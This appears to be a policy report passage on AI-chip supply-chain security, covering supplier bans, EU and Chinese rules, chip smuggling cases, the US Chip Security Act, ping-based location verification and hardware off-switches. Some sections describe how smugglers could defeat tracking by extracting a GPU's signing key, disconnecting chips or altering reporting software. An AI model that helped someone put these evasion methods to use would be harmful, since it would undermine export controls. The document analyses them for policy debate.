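The government can also exclude a single supplier under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the reasons included DeepSeek's known technical vulnerabilities and its legal obligation to give the Chinese government certain access. The parallel orders from the defence and intelligence authorities gave no reasons.

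The same act can be applied to an American company. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk for seeking to restrict how its models could be used. The court considered whether a supplier's actions could limit functions the government considers necessary, and did not require hostile intent. Anthropic won a separate case in California against a designation under another statute. An official finding of "supply-chain risk" may therefore mean a suspected backdoor or only a disagreement over terms of use.

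### European law

The European Union's main law in this area, the Cyber Resilience Act, regulates hardware and software products sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It has been in force since December 2024. Makers must design products securely, check the components they buy, list the software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

The act classes "FPGAs with security-related functionalities" as important products, along with processors and ASICs that have such functionalities. The maker of such an FPGA can assess it itself if it follows recognised European standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the product or the maker's quality system. The act's list of important products does not name GPUs.

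Most duties begin on 11 December 2027. They will not apply to products already on the market by then, including many FPGAs now in factories and telephone networks, unless the maker substantially modifies them. The five-year minimum also looks short for a part that may stay on sale for 25 years, though makers must take the expected period of use into account.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. This deadline is shorter than the Chinese one, but the rule covers far fewer flaws, because China also requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers may not yet know about.

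In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in critical sectors. Mobile network operators would have to remove such suppliers' equipment. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

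### Chinese purchasing limits

China applies the same argument to American companies. In May 2023 its internet regulator said that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It cited serious security problems but published no technical findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found a flaw, feared American law or was retaliating for US export controls.

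In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. China did not publish this guidance, so it is hard to establish exactly what it covers and whether it still applies. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. American export limits also cut those sales, so the figures do not show how much the Chinese guidance reduced them.

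Chinese regulators already questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include in the annual defence bill, would add an American tracking requirement that those regulators could cite.

### Origin against product evidence

Rules based on the supplier are easy to apply because a purchasing officer can check a name against a list. By contrast, Britain needed about 40 cleared specialists to study one company's products and still reached only limited assurance. Supplier rules can also address risks that arise after a chip is tested, since a company that signs firmware can change the product the next year, and its government may order it to.

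That reasoning is strongest where the maker keeps control after the sale, as with GPU firmware or a server's management controller. It is weaker for memory, because a DRAM chip has no network connection and normally receives no firmware updates. The chip could still contain a Trojan that returned false data or, like the DDRop device, dropped selected writes. But a server that could detect such behaviour would be protected against bad memory from every maker, whereas excluding CXMT protects it only against CXMT's chips.

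Yet two of the three companies named in Section 5949 make memory. Security alone does not explain their inclusion well. The FAR Council also cites supply disruption as a reason for the rule, and The Korea Times reports that government money helped CXMT enter the industry. A government may reasonably want to avoid depending on a rival's subsidised factories, but that is a concern about availability, and the ban should not count as evidence that anyone has tampered with the chips.

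Restricting suppliers can raise costs for buyers. Constantin (2026), in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, reports that Apple sought permission to buy from the company as memory prices quadrupled. CXMT was by then on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and it sued over the listing in August, according to AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026). Some lawmakers went further in July and demanded that the Commerce Secretary ban imports of Chinese memory chips and ask allies to do the same (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*).

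Supplier bans also don't address the best-documented weaknesses in AI servers. AMI's management firmware let intruders skip the login, and Nvidia's driver accepted false values from a hijacked card. Both companies are American, so neither would appear on a list of foreign adversaries. Assessors applying European-style product rules could catch such flaws if they looked for them, but they would probably miss a well-disguised backdoor.

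Product rules and supplier bans address different threats, and a buyer with much to lose has reason to use both. For ordinary purchases, product rules have the advantage of making every supplier improve. Supplier bans make most sense for critical systems and for parts whose makers can update them remotely. Section 5949 adds a prohibition for critical systems but treats a memory chip and an updatable processor alike.

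### Norms against state tampering

None of these laws stops the buyer's own government from tampering with products. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, with American, Chinese and Russian members, agreed on voluntary norms for states. Under these norms, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly called on states to follow the group's report, and a later group elaborated the norms in 2021. The norms still leave room for a state to argue that its own hidden function is not harmful.

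Levite proposed firmer commitments in 2019. Governments would prohibit "systemic" interventions, such as weakening an encryption standard or a whole class of products. A Trojan in every unit of a popular FPGA would therefore break the commitment. Governments would also limit the scale of other interventions and prepare to repair the damage if one came to light. Levite considers a complete ban on tampering neither possible nor necessarily desirable, so an implant in one suspect's router might still be allowed.

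Levite also wants governments to let companies keep supporting and updating equipment they have already sold. This would constrain espionage and also sanctions, such as those that undermined Britain's oversight of Huawei.

Enforcement is the weak point. Levite suggests creating an independent international body to diagnose vulnerabilities and letting governments deny contracts to those who break the rules. Exclusion would then depend on what a supplier or state had done, which is fairer than judging by nationality. But the body would have to show that a flaw was deliberate and identify who ordered it.

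## Tracking and control functions required by governments

A government can also openly require a control function. The US Congress is close to passing a law that would require American AI accelerators sold abroad to have some way of showing that nobody has diverted them to countries such as China. A foreign buyer would still have to trust that the function does only what the law describes. In 2025, Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of having already built tracking and remote shutdown into its chips.

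### The smuggling cases

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is indisputable that restricted chips still reach unauthorised countries, including China, but that the exact volume is unknown.

Most of the public evidence of chip smuggling comes from criminal cases and press reports. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It had brought a similar case in November 2025 over chips allegedly sent through Thailand and Malaysia. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained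 its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which were then Nvidia's most advanced.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that US authorities began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, then returned to the job 11 days later.

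Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Legal sales are large. A House committee says the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

FDD Action also cites chips made by TSMC that were found in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Tracking would not have caught these chips, because they were not Nvidia products running Nvidia's firmware, and whoever ordered them could leave out any tracking function.

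### The H20 dispute

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It would also require the department to study further measures, including ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, had described a plan of his own that month that went further. It might prevent chips from starting in a restricted country, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. He told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for tracking, though not for disabling them. Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them.

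The H20 was a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues and asked it to explain the risk of backdoors. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track location and be shut down remotely, according to a report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

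Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial on the company's blog on 5 August and argued that governments should not ask for such functions.

The regulator has published no evidence of a backdoor, such as a test result, firmware sample or document, and it named no expert. Its wording resembles earlier statements by Foster and some American researchers, but they were describing what chips could be made to do. A GPU that can sign a message and receive new firmware could gain a location function through an update, but that doesn't show that the H20 had one.

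Nvidia's denial is also hard for outsiders to confirm because its GPU firmware is closed. A shutdown function would not need special circuits. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could in principle issue a version that disabled the GPU, though the owner would have to install it.

Large Chinese buyers seem to have accepted the risk. In early 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance sent comments on the conditions Washington planned for sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Their comments show how much they needed the chips, but are little evidence of whether the chips are safe.

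### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks, one of its backers (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

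Eastland reported on 4 December that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include it, with minimal changes. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* reported a day later that the White House had signalled support for some of the chip measures, including tracking. Congress had not yet released the final package, which both chambers must still pass and the president must sign, so details could change.

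The latest public text of the bill, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, differs considerably from the original. Many of the changes were already in a draft from late August 2025, four weeks after the Chinese summons (Huizenga (2025), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*).

| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | How to comply | Disabling chips |
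| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Location verification on the chip | Commerce must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips |
| August 2025 draft | One year | Audits, company attestations, pings or another approved method | The law does not require Commerce to demand a kill switch |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | The same choices | The law does not direct Commerce to demand a kill switch |

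Under the June text, inspectors could count the chips at the customer's site. A company headquartered in the United States could instead declare that it can account for all its chips, provided it controls their operation, repair and disposal. Alternatively, the chip could answer signals from a trusted server, known as pings, or the Commerce Department could accept another method. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might therefore comply without any tracking function in its GPUs.

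If the law took effect in late December 2026 with the June deadlines, the department would have to report on suitable mechanisms by July 2027, propose rules by September and impose the requirement by the end of 2027. It would then review possible enhancements within two years of enactment and in each of the following three years, and could require them.

The requirement would cover accelerators designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or network switches. It would not apply to chips inside the United States. Legal exports would be covered as well as suspicious ones, so an H200 sold to Alibaba under licence would need a mechanism unless the department set different rules for different regions. Chinese regulators therefore have a reason to object even if they do not want to protect smugglers.

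The June text of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. The act would not prohibit a kill switch, however, and a separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Supporters overstate the clause on kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

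### How a ping limits the chip's possible location

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed, as in remote attestation. The server measures the time t between sending the number and receiving the reply. The signal has to travel there and back and cannot move faster than light, so the distance d to the chip satisfies:

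d ≤ ct / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably less than 1,000 kilometres away. The server should still use the higher figure, because a smuggler might have a faster link, such as microwave radio.

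A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be, so a chip in China cannot be made to appear close to a server in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to have a data centre, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 13 milliseconds would rule it out. A chip just over the causeway in Malaysia should easily reply in that time.

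Ordinary delays can make a chip's location uncertain even when nobody is disguising it. If a chip takes one millisecond to sign, the radius of the circle it could be in grows by 150 kilometres. That is unimportant near Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all their circles. Research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

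In the open, GPS is more precise than pinging a chip to find its location, but it is easy to fake and its signals do not reach inside data centres (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). A ping does not reveal the data that the chip is processing.

### Stolen keys and chips that do not answer

The reply time shows where the signing key is, which may not be where the GPU is. Someone who extracts the key from a GPU can put it in a cheap computer near the landmark server and move the GPU to China, and every reply will still be fast and correctly signed. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the keys, and a smuggler has unlimited physical access.

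Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors, but no comparable public result exists for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to repeat the extraction for every chip, which would be slow for a shipment of thousands. A flaw that let software read the keys would be far worse, because the same method would work on every chip.

Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. The method would need to work across many thousands of similar chips, and a smuggler might learn to imitate a fingerprint.

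Relaying can defeat ordinary attestation, but it does not work here because the extra journey to the real GPU in China would make the reply too slow.

Smugglers can also disconnect the chip. A GPU can train models without internet access, so a missing reply may be the only sign of diversion. The June text would let the department require a report, after allowing time for repairs, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place. But chips also go offline because of faults, maintenance and bankruptcies. If a million tracked chips were abroad and one in a thousand went offline each month for innocent reasons, investigators would have 1,000 false alarms a month to check. Even if they found that a chip had disappeared, the system would not show where it had gone.

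### CSET's estimate of accuracy and cost

CSET compared the methods on how accurate and secure they were, whether regulators could verify the results, and how easily regulators could repeat the checks. It concluded that pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible combination. It rated pings above inventory software, video inspections and having customers mail chips in for checking.

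The best location accuracy found was about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in 0.2 milliseconds. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres has it or who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore might be running an American company's service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department has tried to address part of this problem with rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

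CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and expects pings to become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. An earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because CSET's preferred system also includes inspectors.

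CSET thinks tracking would help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but says the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It advises letting companies try different methods before the government chooses one, making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and having a certified third party run the servers. Using a third party matters for trust as well as efficiency, because a company that sells chips has a reason not to look hard for missing ones.

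### The Clipper chip comparison

In his August 2025 post, Reber compared mandatory controls on GPUs with the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen with a warrant. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but block the government's access. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the data that investigators needed to identify the key, so a user could find a false value that passed the check after about 65,000 tries on average. The government gave up the plan within a few years.

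The comparison with Clipper works well for some proposals and badly for others. Clipper's purpose was to give investigators access to calls, whereas a ping does not let the government read a customer's data. A remote shutdown would be closer to Clipper, because whoever obtained the keys could harm every owner. The flaw Blaze found let users evade the government, as a smuggler with a stolen key could evade tracking. It did not expose ordinary callers to criminals, so it suggests a different lesson from Reber's.

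Location checks would still add some risk. They would need new firmware to handle messages from outside, which could contain exploitable mistakes. A register of the location and owner of every exported accelerator would also be valuable to spies and thieves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised the firmware risk and warned that the bill's further studies might lead to a kill switch or deliberately reduced performance. The August and June texts dropped the explicit study of modifying chips, which answers part of that criticism. The June text also requires the department to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when it considers enhancements.

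### Whether the industry can do it

The industry also argues that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable.

Foster says Nvidia has taken a different position in private. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said in technical discussions that Nvidia could of course track its chips, but never put anything in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account alone is weak evidence.

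Other evidence supports his basic point. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that others have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who co-wrote the proposal for chips that enforce agreed rules, told AI Frontiers that adding the function would take little work because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate.

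Nvidia has also built tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which was introduced in 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software to show which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also promised follow-up visits to customers' sites. Jensen Huang was due to testify in Congress that week.

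The software is an open-source program on the customer's server that reads data from the GPU and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses communication delays. On Blackwell and newer chips, cryptographic attestation can confirm that the components are genuine. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how auditors will verify location.

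So Nvidia can track the chips of customers who cooperate. For smuggling, the more important question is whether it can track the chips of customers who try to deceive it. The customer controls the server on which the program runs and could change the program or the data it sends. Attestation would make it harder to fake a chip's identity, but it would not by itself prove the chip's location. The industry's doubts therefore seem exaggerated for honest customers but reasonable for determined smugglers.

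### Chips that enforce limits

Tracking cannot stop a stolen chip from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, with each chip checking its licence before connecting. Two research proposals describe how chips could enforce such limits.

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would add a separate secure processor to an accelerator. This processor would examine the work the accelerator was about to do, or the data passing through it, and block anything that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A protective enclosure would detect attempts to open the device and could disable it. Authorised parties could update the rules, so states would not have to settle them before the chip was made. However, this update authority would be a target, because anyone who captured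 it could change what every chip permits.

Petrie has also proposed an embedded off-switch made of thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit would generate a random number and block a function that the accelerator needs until it received a newly signed licence containing that number.

The many copies are meant to defeat a smuggler with laboratory equipment. If an attacker can disable any one circuit with 99 percent probability, and the chip has 1,000 circuits that all have to open, the chance of disabling every one is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. This assumes the attempts are independent. A mistake in the shared design would appear in all the copies, and an attacker who stole the licensing key could open every circuit on every chip without physically tampering with the chips.

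### What a rival state would need

An off-switch that can disable smuggled chips can also disable lawfully owned ones if the licensing authority turns against their owners. A Chinese data centre using these chips would depend on the licence issuer to keep renewing its licences, and one missed renewal could shut it down. A promise by the US government not to use the switch would be an axiomatic ground for trust, and China has no reason to give it much weight.

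Sharing the keys between governments helps only if they choose the right rule for combining them. If a chip needs a fresh licence signed by both states, either can stop it by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips, so the other cannot hold it to a limit. A third option would let the chip run by default and restrict it only when both states had signed the restriction. That would prevent either state from shutting down the other's chips alone, but a smuggled chip would keep running if its new holder blocked the message.

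The rival would also need to examine the chip's design and firmware, confirm that no other key could issue commands, and check randomly chosen chips against the design, because a second, hidden off-switch would defeat the agreement. Reproducible builds could provide this check for the firmware, but nothing comparable exists yet for the silicon of a whole AI chip. If each firmware update also needed both signatures, neither state could change the firmware alone, but an urgent security fix would have to wait for the slower state to sign.

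Reciprocity is a further condition, which the Chip Security Act is not designed to meet. Its requirements exclude chips inside the United States, consistent with its purpose of enforcing American export law. But a mechanism required only of one side's customers cannot reassure the other side about how the first uses its own chips.

Baker and colleagues consider both monitoring devices attached to AI chips and functions built into the chips. Each government could build or inspect a simple external device more easily than a leading GPU, much as a small FPGA can check jobs for a processor its owner does not fully trust. Such a device could observe or limit the connections between chips without relying on a secret stored in the accelerator. It would not detect accelerators that a state had never declared, so the two governments would also need inspectors or reliable records from the factories.
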